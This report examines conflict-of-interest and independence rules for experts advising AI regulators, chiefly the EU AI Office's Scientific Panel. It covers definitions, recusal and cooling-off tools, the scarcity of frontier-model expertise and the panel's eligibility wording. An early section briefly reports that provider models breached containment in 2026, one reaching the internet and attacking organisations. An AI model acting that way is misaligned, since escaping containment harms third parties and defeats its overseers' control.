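# Independence rules for experts who advise AI regulators, and the small pool of people who understand frontier models

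## What independence means for an expert adviser, and why regulators ask for it

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on outside experts because few of their own officials have built or tested the systems they oversee. Many governments also want those experts to be independent of the *providers*, the companies and other bodies that develop AI models and put them on the market. Such experts are hard to find because much of the deepest knowledge of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, belongs to people whom the providers employ, pay or used to employ. Regulators use independence rules to decide which of those people may advise them, and on what terms.

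The European Union faced this problem in the second half of 2026. That summer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that a model under test had reached the internet and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Google made a similar admission about its Gemini model in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, had to judge how serious these incidents were, but the people who knew most about them, who had set up the tests and could read the logs, worked for the companies involved.

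The EU AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Its Scientific Panel, sixty outside experts whom the Commission had appointed in June, contributed questions. The companies had to describe every time a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations and fines of up to 3% of yearly sales could follow. This work requires people who know which questions to ask a provider and notice when an answer leaves something out. An engineer who had run tests inside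 a provider would be good at both, but might well not meet an independence rule.

### What an adviser does

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) sets out the panel's duties, which are fairly representative of what AI regulators want from experts. Members advise on whether a general-purpose AI model, one able to perform a wide range of tasks, belongs in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, where the provider has heavier duties. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, a decision that requires judgement. Members help to design tests and benchmarks, and may carry out evaluations for the Commission. They can also raise an alarm, which the Act calls a qualified alert, and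 can ask for a provider's confidential documents and explain them to officials.

The panel's role here is advisory. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel's members must back an alert, and the AI Office then decides whether to act on it or close it. If a third of the members agree, the panel's *rapporteur* (the member in charge of a task) can request a provider's documents, but the Office can refuse. Still, officials who called in experts because they lacked the knowledge themselves are in a weak position to overrule them, so a good deal of the judgement may happen at the advisory stage.

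Advising a regulator also differs from representing a group's interests to it. Alongside the panel, the Commission appointed an Advisory Forum. It has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026). One of its two co-chairs represents commercial views and the other non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company employee who argues the company's case in the Forum is doing their job, but would have a conflict of interest if they did so on the panel, because panel members serve in a personal capacity and may neither seek nor take instructions.

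### Conflicts of interest and the ties behind them

Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* quotes a widely used definition from the US Institute of Medicine, which describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that judgement about a primary interest "will be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a medical researcher that includes the welfare of patients, and for an AI adviser it would be an accurate account of what a model can do and how it might fail. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students and colleagues.

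The definition of a conflict of interest is about risk, so telling experts that they have one does not accuse them of anything. The OECD (2003), an organisation of mostly rich countries, says in its guidelines for public officials that when a private interest has in fact compromised someone's work, it should be called misconduct, abuse of office or even corruption.

The same guidelines separate three kinds of conflict. If an adviser owns shares in a provider, her conflict is *actual* when the regulator wants her opinion on that provider's newest model. It is *potential* when she works only on matters that do not touch the provider, and becomes actual if her duties change to include it. An *apparent* or *perceived* conflict is one that outsiders see, but definitions differ. For the OECD, a conflict is apparent when the interest looks as if it could sway the official but in fact could not.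 The Victorian Public Sector Commission's *Definition*, from Australia, requires only that people could reasonably believe in the influence. An inquiry that finds the interest could not sway an official can therefore clear her under the OECD's wording, but not under the Australian wording if the belief is still reasonable. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also takes the broader approach, counting any interest that may compromise an expert's independence or "be reasonably perceived to compromise" it.

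The Victorian commission also describes a *conflict of duty*, between a public role and an obligation to another organisation. For example, the director of a non-profit that tests models for providers may own no shares but still have a duty to the non-profit to keep its clients happy.

Applicants to the European panel had to fill in a declaration of interests, a form listing their jobs, funding, shares and other ties. A regulator can check some of these ties far more easily than others.

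| Tie | What applicants to the EU panel must declare | How easily a regulator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Current employment | Any post, paid or unpaid, with an organisation that has an interest in the field | Easily; employers are seldom secret |
| Contract or consultancy | The same, including informal advisory work | With difficulty; contracts are often confidential |
| Shares | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its votes | Hardly at all without the expert's own word |
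| Research funding | Support in the past five years, to the expert or to the expert's institution | In part; publications often name funders, but money that passes through a foundation is easy to miss |
| Past employment | Posts in the past five years | Easily, though not whether the expert kept shares on leaving |
| Hoped-for future employment | No question of its own, but experts must report upcoming activities | Almost never, until the expert moves |
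| Family | Relevant interests of spouse, children and parents, as far as the expert knows | With difficulty |
| Public commitment to a view | Testimony for an organisation, or a position in which the expert defended an opinion, in the past five years | Easily; the hard part is deciding what it proves |

The AI Office checks applications against public information such as publications. This works best for ties that leave a public trace, and the prospect of future employment leaves the least. The OECD regards negotiating for a job while still in public office as a conflict, but a young researcher can hope that a provider will hire her one day without having negotiated anything. Even moves that do take place are poorly tracked. According to the OECD's *Conflict of interest*, only nine member countries collect data on how often people move in and out of the public sector. Public commitment to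 a view is easy to see, but a regulator that excluded people for it would lose most of those who have published worthwhile opinions.

### Why regulators ask for independence

The most familiar argument for independence is that ties to a company can bias an expert's judgement. Few experts would knowingly call a dangerous model safe to please an employer, so unnoticed bias is probably the larger worry. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that safety claims rest on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. An expert who spent years at a company that considered two weeks of testing thorough may, in good faith, apply the same standard on the advisory panel.

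When something like this happens to a whole agency, and it comes to serve the industry it oversees, it is usually called *capture*. Capture can happen without bribes, or even industry jobs. Martino Lena argues that providers' own criteria and know-how still partly determine what compliance means, and even what "frontier" means. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. A regulator that relies on providers in these ways could appoint a panel with no ties to industry and still largely share the industry's view of itself.

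This is also the best objection to the argument from bias. Advisers who know only what providers publish are easy to mislead, and a former insider may be the only person present who knows where a test was weak. Ambition and loyalty to one's own earlier papers also distort judgement, and employment rules don't remove them. A regulator can at least discount a bias it knows about, but this takes expertise, and officials who had enough of it would not need the panel. Researchers have studied how much industry ties change advice, particularly on American drug committees.

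Trade secrets raise a different problem, which arises even when advisers are honest. An adviser who reads a provider's confidential file learns how that company trains and protects its models, and if she works for a competitor, she cannot forget this when she returns to her job. Confidentiality rules address this danger more directly than independence rules do. On the European panel, only the rapporteur and the contributors to a task may see a provider's documents, for a limited time, and the rapporteur must first promise to use them solely for the stated purpose. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. These limits also bind independent members, who could join a provider the following year. Secrecy is therefore a strong reason to exclude people on a rival's payroll, but a weak reason to exclude someone who holds a grant or a few shares.

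Regulators also ask for independence to protect public trust, which is why the Commission publishes its panel members' declarations. They fear episodes like the one at the United Nations, which acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel in September 2026, after Ahmed (2026) investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). Such ties make news whether or not they influenced the panel's work. But a standard based on appearance has no obvious limit. These ties to the companies were indirect, and in a small field a determined reporter could probably find a similar link for almost anyone. A panel would also lose the public's trust if it overlooked a dangerous model, even if its members' declarations showed no conflicts.

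The last argument is legal. In the leading European case, the French laboratory D & A Pharma wanted to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave a negative opinion. When the company asked for a second look, the committee consulted a group of experts and gave another negative opinion, and in July 2020 the Commission refused authorisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled that refusal, according to its *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), in part because one member of the expert group had a conflict of interest. The agency had also convened the wrong kind of expert group. The conflict mattered even though the expert had only advised a committee, whose opinion informed the Commission. The company did not have to prove that the expert was biased, because an overlap of functions is enough, whatever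 the person's conduct (Global Compliance News, 2024).

The case is relevant to AI regulators because the deciding issue was objective impartiality, which is part of the right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That right applies beyond medicines. A provider facing a fine of 3% of its yearly sales would have a strong incentive to examine the panel's declarations closely.

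But this kind of caution began to hurt patients within days. The EMA discarded its neurology group's advice on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, and the approval process stalled for reasons unrelated to the drug, according to Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations*. Rare diseases will probably be particularly difficult, according to a commentary on Lexis+, because few experts are well qualified and most of them inevitably work for the industry too. Frontier AI may have a similar shortage of independent experts.

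### The instruments, from strictest to mildest

A regulator that finds a conflict has more choices than yes and no.

- Exclusion bars people with a given tie from serving at all.
- A cooling-off period makes them wait: a fixed time must pass between working for a company and advising on it, or the reverse.
- Divestment means getting rid of the interest, usually by selling shares. It does nothing about a former career or a spouse's job.
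- Recusal means stepping aside from a particular discussion or vote. The Commission can impose it on its panel members, and can also keep them out of drafting. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that seldom recur, which fits badly if the same handful of providers comes up at every meeting.
- A hearing without a vote lets a conflicted specialist, or *hearing expert*, give evidence but not draft or vote. The EMA policy quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024) worked much like this for doctors who led a company's trial: they could discuss the drug but took no part in the final deliberations.
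- A waiver is official permission to take part despite a known conflict, typically because the regulator cannot find the same expertise elsewhere.
- Disclosure requires only that experts declare their ties. The OECD warns that a declaration does not in itself resolve a conflict; somebody still has to read it and act.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Any independence rule can admit a biased adviser or turn away a knowledgeable one, and the same ties often produce both the bias and the knowledge. The Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) acknowledges that patients benefit when doctors and researchers work with drug companies, but warns that the financial ties between them threaten professional judgement. Stricter rules keep out more biased advisers but also more knowledgeable ones. The OECD cautioned in 2003 that excessive strictness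 can be counter-productive or deter people from public office altogether.

Appointing a biased adviser is a more visible mistake than turning away an expert who would have helped. Journalists and courts can find a biased adviser's name, published declaration and perhaps voting record, but nobody reports on the questions an absent expert would have asked. Officials who answer to the press and the courts are therefore likely to be too strict, even where turning people away does more harm.

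The harm a biased adviser can do depends on the role. One member of a sixty-person panel cannot alone pass an alert that needs 31 votes. A biased rapporteur can do far more harm, because rapporteurs read documents that most of the panel never sees, and a regulator could sensibly hold them to a stricter standard than ordinary members. Excluding everyone with ties to a provider does little harm if hundreds of equally good specialists remain, but if only a few dozen do, the regulator may end up with nobody who has inside knowledge of a frontier model.

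## How many people understand frontier models, and who employs them

Respondents to the European Union's consultation on its panel disagreed about how scarce qualified experts are. The scarcity depends largely on what "understanding frontier models" means, because some of the relevant knowledge exists only inside providers and some is about as easy to find in a university as at a provider.

### What there is to understand

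An adviser may need to know how companies train the largest models, how to test what a model can do, how to build safeguards against misuse, how to protect the *weights* (a model's learned numbers) from theft, and how the technology affects society. People outside these companies can learn part of each subject.

| Kind of knowledge | What outsiders can learn | What mostly stays inside |
|---|---|---|
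| Training the largest models | Methods, from papers and smaller open models | Data, failed runs, and the experience of runs that no university could pay for |
| Testing capabilities | How to design tests and run them on released models | Results on unreleased models and on versions without safeguards |
| Building safeguards | Techniques, using models whose weights anyone can download | How well the live safeguards hold up, from logs of attempted misuse |
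| Securing weights | Most of the craft, which banks and cloud companies also need | Who has access to what, and past break-ins |
| Effects on society | Surveys, labour statistics, field studies | Records of how people use the products |

Training is the hardest of these to learn outside the frontier companies. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only four with open-source code. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) points out that few universities can afford the fixed costs of data, specialised hardware and cloud computing. But an outsider can train a smaller model and learn a lot from it. According to Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is almost 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok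 4 and gets comparable results on several benchmarks.

Advisers rarely have to train a model, though. They have to judge whether a provider's evidence supports its claims, and the main obstacle is missing information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveal whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. It recommends that auditors see model internals, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. A skilled tester who had never worked for a provider could probably learn to make good use of such material within weeks, but no regulator could give her the experience of a large training run that quickly.

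Outsiders may even be ahead of AI companies in understanding AI's effects on society. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted published papers and found that AI companies have consistently given low priority to research on policy, governance and what happens after a model is released. That count leaves out unpublished research, though, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that most findings about technology's harms remain trade secrets and that researchers' access to company data has worsened in recent years.

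### Who employs them

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities made one, according to Stanford HAI; the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. The research institute Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand, choosing models for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or citations, so the list doesn't include every model. Because it counts models rather than people, it shows where people can get experience building them but is little help in estimating how many people could assess one.

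Akcigit and colleagues linked publications to employment records at the US Census Bureau and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The 2019 figure is now old, and it covers only people in the United States who had published, mostly on AI or a neighbouring topic, so it leaves out engineers who never publish. Industry's share is presumably higher among people who work on frontier models.

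Universities are gaining young AI researchers, and the usual talk of a brain drain looks overdone for this group. In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, 145 into academia and 9 into government, according to Stanford HAI, which uses a Computing Research Association survey. Industry's share was 65%, or about 63% counting graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation. The share had peaked at 77% in 2022. Since then, the number going into industry has barely changed, while the number going into academia has nearly doubled, from 79. But a regulator would seldom ask someone with a new PhD to judge a provider's safety case, so these graduates will need some years of experience before they count towards the pool.

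Far fewer people specialise in safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an online post, estimated that about 600 people (in full-time equivalents) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. The author looked through organisations' staff pages and publications, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. At least one reader thought the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were surprisingly small, and the author agreed that they could be too low, in which case most of the people missing from the count work at frontier AI companies.

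Published papers give a rough idea of how safety research is divided between AI companies and outside researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credited the academic institutions it covered with 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the companies with 255, after splitting each paper among its authors' institutions. The academic share was 63%, which suggests that providers' staff are not the only people who understand the subject. However, safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (20%) than of the universities' (14%), and companies do not publish everything they find. They may also be publishing less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences has fallen notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Akcigit and colleagues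 found that researchers who move permanently from a university to a company write 65% fewer papers a year.

### The pay gap

Akcigit and colleagues also measured pay. In 2001, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2015 dollars, about twice the $301,000 earned by the best-paid 1% in universities. By 2021, the top 1% in industry earned $1.94 million, about five times the $392,000 earned by their university counterparts. Most researchers in both sectors earn far less, but pay at the top matters for advisory panels because regulators want the most accomplished people.

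The gap has probably grown since. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that in June 2025 technology companies were offering some new AI PhDs high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. By January 2026, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were reportedly using cash packages of that size to attract and keep top staff (Fortune, 2026). Governments hired only 9 of the new PhDs in 2024 and can hardly compete with such offers.

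Independence rules widen the difference further for anyone who might later want to work for a provider. A young researcher who joins a panel with a strict cooling-off period may be giving up a year or two of industry pay for a part-time advisory role. Some who accept will care a great deal about public service and others will have no industry offers, and a regulator cannot always tell them apart.

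### Academics with ties to industry

A university post does not guarantee independence either. Akcigit and colleagues find that AI academics have earned a growing share of their income from second jobs since about 2017. Their data omit many consultancies because American companies report payments to contractors on different tax forms.

Estimates of how many academics have ties to industry vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers declared company funding, which is a lower bound because authors may leave funders out. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that 28% of papers about language processing had at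 least one industry-affiliated author. About a tenth of those had only industry authors, so roughly a quarter of all papers in that field had both industry and academic authors. An older study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

These figures are all shares of papers, so one academic with many papers can raise them considerably. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) counted people in a neighbouring field and found that 14% of authors had ties to Meta, the company behind Facebook, and that repeated collaboration and funding were concentrated among a small number of academics. If AI is similar, a rule against company funding would leave most academics eligible but might exclude many of the famous ones. In Gnewuch and Ruas's data, 12% of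 industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none, so a regulator that selects experts by citations will tend to pick people with industry ties.

Regulators would also have trouble finding experts' industry ties. Even academics with ten years of industry funding and collaboration declared relevant ties in only about 58% of their papers, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. Some of these omissions are probably innocent. Most scientists know they should report direct payments and shares, but they disagree on whether past funding, special access to data or joint work counts as a competing interest, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Past industry jobs don't appear in acknowledgements, so a count based on acknowledgements misses former employees.

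### People who leave

Former employees could bring inside knowledge without a current salary from a provider, and several well-known departures in 2026 drew attention to them. In late August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, a *third-party evaluator*, which is an organisation outside the providers that tests their models or checks their safety practices (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). On 9 September, another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation over concerns that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Their support is some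 evidence that employees can openly criticise their own employer, although criticising the industry in general is easier than telling a regulator that a colleague's test was poor.

A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to employees of frontier companies (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He conceded the main argument for staying, that insiders have "vastly more information and resources than the public does". A researcher who takes his advice becomes easier for a regulator to appoint, but immediately starts to lose touch with the newest models.

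Whether leavers become independent also depends on where they go. Bengio invites them to join organisations like his own non-profit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. But LawZero aims to build safe AI, and if it put a model on the market, EU law could treat it as a provider too. Its staff would then face the same difficulty as Google's. Many prominent leavers join a competitor, which keeps their knowledge current but adds nobody to the independent pool. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

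Former employees who don't join a competitor may still have ties to their old company. Many own shares or options, which can be hard to sell while the company is private and may be worth a lot later. Fortune notes that the founding team's equity at young AI companies could eventually be worth billions. An adviser with such a holding has a stronger interest in a decision that favours the company than most salaried staff do. Former employees are also usually still bound by confidentiality. One who knows that a particular test was weak may not be free to say so, but can still help officials work out what a thorough test would involve and which records a company should have.

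Someone who resigned in protest raises the opposite worry, that they may be biased against their former employer. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Coxon accused AI firms of recklessly rushing to build self-improving models. He may be right, but a provider facing a fine would surely object if he helped decide its case. A regulator could reasonably use people like him to design tests for the whole industry and keep them out of decisions about their former employer.

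### How quickly inside knowledge dates

Cooling-off periods are based on the assumption that time weakens a person's loyalty to an old employer, but time also makes the person's knowledge less useful. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier only if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. By that definition, an engineer who waits two years before advising a regulator will probably have no first-hand experience of any frontier model, unless it is one she helped to plan before she left. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions about a particular system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

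Other knowledge lasts longer. Brundage and colleagues say that governance and safety culture are among the parts of a company that change more slowly, so auditors can review them periodically, while the faster-changing parts need automated monitoring. Someone who sat in on release decisions in 2024 may still have a good idea of who can stop a launch and what pressure those people face. Testing skills probably fall in between, because the methods change faster than the ways testers can mislead themselves when using them.

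A cooling-off period may deprive a regulator of less knowledge than it seems to. Former employees have often promised not to disclose the facts that go out of date fastest, such as the settings of a current safeguard, so a regulator that needs those facts has to demand them from the provider, whoever sits on its panel. Most of the longer-lasting knowledge would still be useful after six months or a year, but a good deal of it would be out of date after five years because the companies change so quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors in both directions, so that people moving from auditing into industry have to wait as well.

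### A worked example

To see how the filters interact, suppose that 1,000 people in the world are qualified to judge a frontier model's safety evidence and that 65% of them work for providers. That percentage is close to industry's share in the studies of researchers and new PhDs, but the other figures are guesses.

| Filter, applied in this order | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
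| Works for a provider | 650 | 350 |
| Has a contract with a provider, or funding from one | 90 | 260 |
| Owns shares in a provider | 60 | 200 |
| Left a provider in the past two years | 55 | 145 |

The employment filter removes by far the most people, and the regulator ends up with 145 candidates. But the order of the later filters affects how many people each one removes. Suppose that 100 of the 260 people who pass the first two filters left a provider recently, and that 45 of those 100 still own shares. If the regulator applied the cooling-off filter before the one on shares, cooling-off would remove 100 people and shares only 15, but the final number would be the same.

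Because of this overlap, relaxing one rule may bring back few people if the others stay in place. Dropping only the filter on shares brings back 15 people, and dropping only the cooling-off period brings back 55, but dropping both brings back 115, bringing the total to 260. Similarly, if 600 of the 650 employees own shares in their employer, a regulator that admitted employees but still barred shareholders would gain at most 50 people. It would gain none if it also kept the cooling-off period, which starts only when an employee leaves.

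Suppose the regulator instead gives outsiders secure access to models. Another 600 specialists at universities, security firms and non-profits have the skills but have never seen an unreleased model or a provider's internal test results. After a year of access, half of them are qualified. Of these 300 people, 60 have contracts with providers or funding from them, another 20 own shares in providers and another 10 recently left one. The other 210 pass every filter, which raises the number of candidates from 145 to 355.

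In this example, access adds more people than dropping both the share and cooling-off rules, and it adds no conflicted advisers. The result depends on the invented numbers. Access adds more people if more than 115 of the newcomers pass, but it would add fewer if only a few dozen people outside the providers had the necessary skills. The figures on papers and new PhDs suggest that there are more than a few dozen, at least for testing and safeguards.

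Developers currently give outsiders access to non-public material typically through individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, according to Brundage and colleagues. If all 300 newcomers had to sign such contracts, the contract filter would exclude them all and the regulator would be back to 145. A regulator could avoid this by using legal powers to order access, but its new experts would still never have trained a frontier model.

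## The European Union's rule: no employee or contractor of a model provider

The European Union automatically excludes only employees and contractors of model providers from its Scientific Panel. Applicants declare shares, research grants and past employment on a form, and officials decide case by case how to handle them. A stricter draft of the rule would have excluded anyone with a financial interest in a provider.

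### What the panel can set in motion

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. An alert can be expensive for the provider because it allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as carrying systemic risk, which requires the provider to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

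Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, and 31 of the 60 must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks from when the alert is complete to process it, and can ask for more information before that period starts. Requests for a provider's documents follow the same timetable. To make one, the rapporteur needs the backing of 20 members and must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than the task requires.

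Both thresholds are based on the number of members rather than votes cast, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If ten members have to abstain on one provider because of conflicts, an alert about that provider still needs 31 votes, which is 62% of the other 50 members. Recusal is supposed to stop people with ties to a provider from influencing a decision, but here it makes an alert about that provider less likely.

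The European Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who drafts an alert on her own initiative gets only travel expenses, and she may not make up the income by consulting for a provider. Most members therefore need another employer, typically a university, a public body or a non-profit.

### From the Act to the call for applicants

Article 68(2)(b) of the AI Act, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, requires experts to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The article does not define independence, but the Act defines a provider very broadly, as any person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even free of charge. OpenAI is a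 provider, but so is a small firm that sells software for sorting job applications, and probably a hospital that builds a diagnostic system and uses it on patients. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research, so most university departments are not providers, but a university that releases a chatbot for general use may well be one.

The Commission had to turn this standard into a test that officials could apply. Article 10(2) of its Implementing Regulation 2025/454 bans employment and contractual ties "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's call for applicants, published in June 2025, bans the same two ties but omits the qualifying words and applies the ban from an earlier date.

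| | Article 68(2)(b) of the AI Act | Article 10(2) of the regulation | The 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties that exclude | Not specified | Employment, contracts | Employment, contracts |
| Must the tie be one that could affect independence? | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Period covered | Not specified | The two-year term | From application to the end of the term |

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. An engineer who was still at a provider in September but planned to leave by Christmas could have served under the regulation's wording, but the wording of the call made them ineligible to apply. An engineer who resigned the day before applying met both rules.

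### Whom each wording excludes

Read literally, the call excludes almost everybody, which the Commission cannot have meant. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI, and most people with a smartphone have accepted terms from some company that provides AI systems. Officials presumably read some limit into the call, and the obvious candidate is the regulation's phrase "could affect". The difference between the two wordings matters for ties closer than a subscription but looser than a consultancy.

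| Person | Automatically excluded under the regulation? | Under the call, read literally? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher on a provider's staff | Yes | Yes |
| Professor whom a provider pays to look for flaws in its models | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Professor who signed an agreement to get free access to an unreleased model | Arguable | Yes |
| Former employee who holds share options under an agreement with the company | Probably | Yes |
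| Former employee with a confidentiality agreement still in force | Arguable | Yes |
| Doctor at a hospital that provides its own diagnostic AI | Arguable | Yes |
| Former employee who owns shares outright and has no other tie | No, but must declare a holding above the threshold | No, but must declare a holding above the threshold |
| Professor whose university has a grant from a provider | No, but must declare it | No, but must declare it |
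| ChatGPT subscriber | No | Yes |

The confidentiality agreement is probably the most important of these cases. Former employees usually remain bound by one, so the call, read literally, would exclude most former insiders for as long as their agreements last. The regulation can be read either way. A confidentiality agreement limits what an expert may tell the panel, which arguably affects her independence, but it gives her no reason to favour her old employer.

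The doctor's case is arguable because the regulation's grammar is ambiguous. If "which could affect" applies to employment as well as contracts, the doctor can answer that a hospital job has no bearing on her opinion of a frontier model. If it applies only to contracts, the rule excludes all employees of every provider, including those of the hospital.

The ban depends more on who signed the contract than on how much money is involved. A professor who accepts €500 from a provider for a day's consulting is probably excluded, but one whose laboratory depends on a €2 million grant from the same company is not, as long as the company's contract is with the university. The ban also seems not to cover staff of a non-profit that tests models for providers, since the non-profit holds the contract.

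The regulation lets the call set selection criteria, so the Commission was probably entitled to be stricter with applicants. But the provision that lets it dismiss a sitting member refers to the regulation's own articles, so a member who signs a minor contract halfway through the term could rely on their softer wording. The Commission doesn't have to dismiss anyone, but if it does, it can appoint a replacement from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat.

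### The declaration form

Many of the ties that the ban misses should appear in the declaration of interests. The form covers jobs, contracts and funding over the past five years, as well as participation in an organisation's internal decisions and voting seats on scientific advisory bodies. It also covers support to the applicant's institution, so a philosopher should probably declare a Google grant to their university's computer scientists. Free computing time would count too, because the form includes non-monetary support.

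The questions about shares and patents cover only what the applicant holds now. The threshold for shares, €10,000 or 5% of the votes, applies to each company separately, so someone could split €90,000 equally among ten large AI companies and have nothing to declare under that heading. The question about family interests counts a registered partner as a spouse but not an unregistered one. An unregistered partner's job at OpenAI would probably still have to be declared under the final question, which covers anything else that could seem to undermine independence.

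If an applicant answers "yes" on the form, officials decide whether the interest conflicts with the panel's work. If it does, they can refuse the applicant or restrict their membership by excluding them from certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes. Under the guidance, the choice between refusal and restriction depends on "the specific circumstances". Officials could therefore reject one applicant with shares in a provider and admit another with the same holding without breaking the rules.

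The Commission must publish members' declarations and CVs, but the regulation does not require it to publish what officials concluded from them. A journalist can learn that a member owns shares in a provider, but not whether the member must abstain when the panel discusses that provider.

### The dispute over the draft

The Commission published its draft regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments for four weeks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The draft said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider and listed "absence of conflict of interest" among the selection criteria, as quoted in the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024).

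A month before the draft appeared, ICCL pressed for strict rules in an open letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). It argued that AI providers had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who wrote that conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Citing the Hopveus judgment, it also warned that providers would challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. ICCL said an excellent and impartial panel would not be hard to find, because the Commission and the member states already fund the best academics. If it did prove hard, ICCL said, conflicted experts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

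Parts of this letter are hard to reconcile. To show how far industry influence had spread, ICCL quoted a US antitrust official, Jonathan Kanter, who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that is true of AI, finding sixty such experts would be hard. The data on conference papers support ICCL's position better than the quotation does, since only about a tenth of papers declared company funding. But the dispute depends on how many publicly funded academics can judge a frontier model's safety evidence, which ICCL did not estimate.

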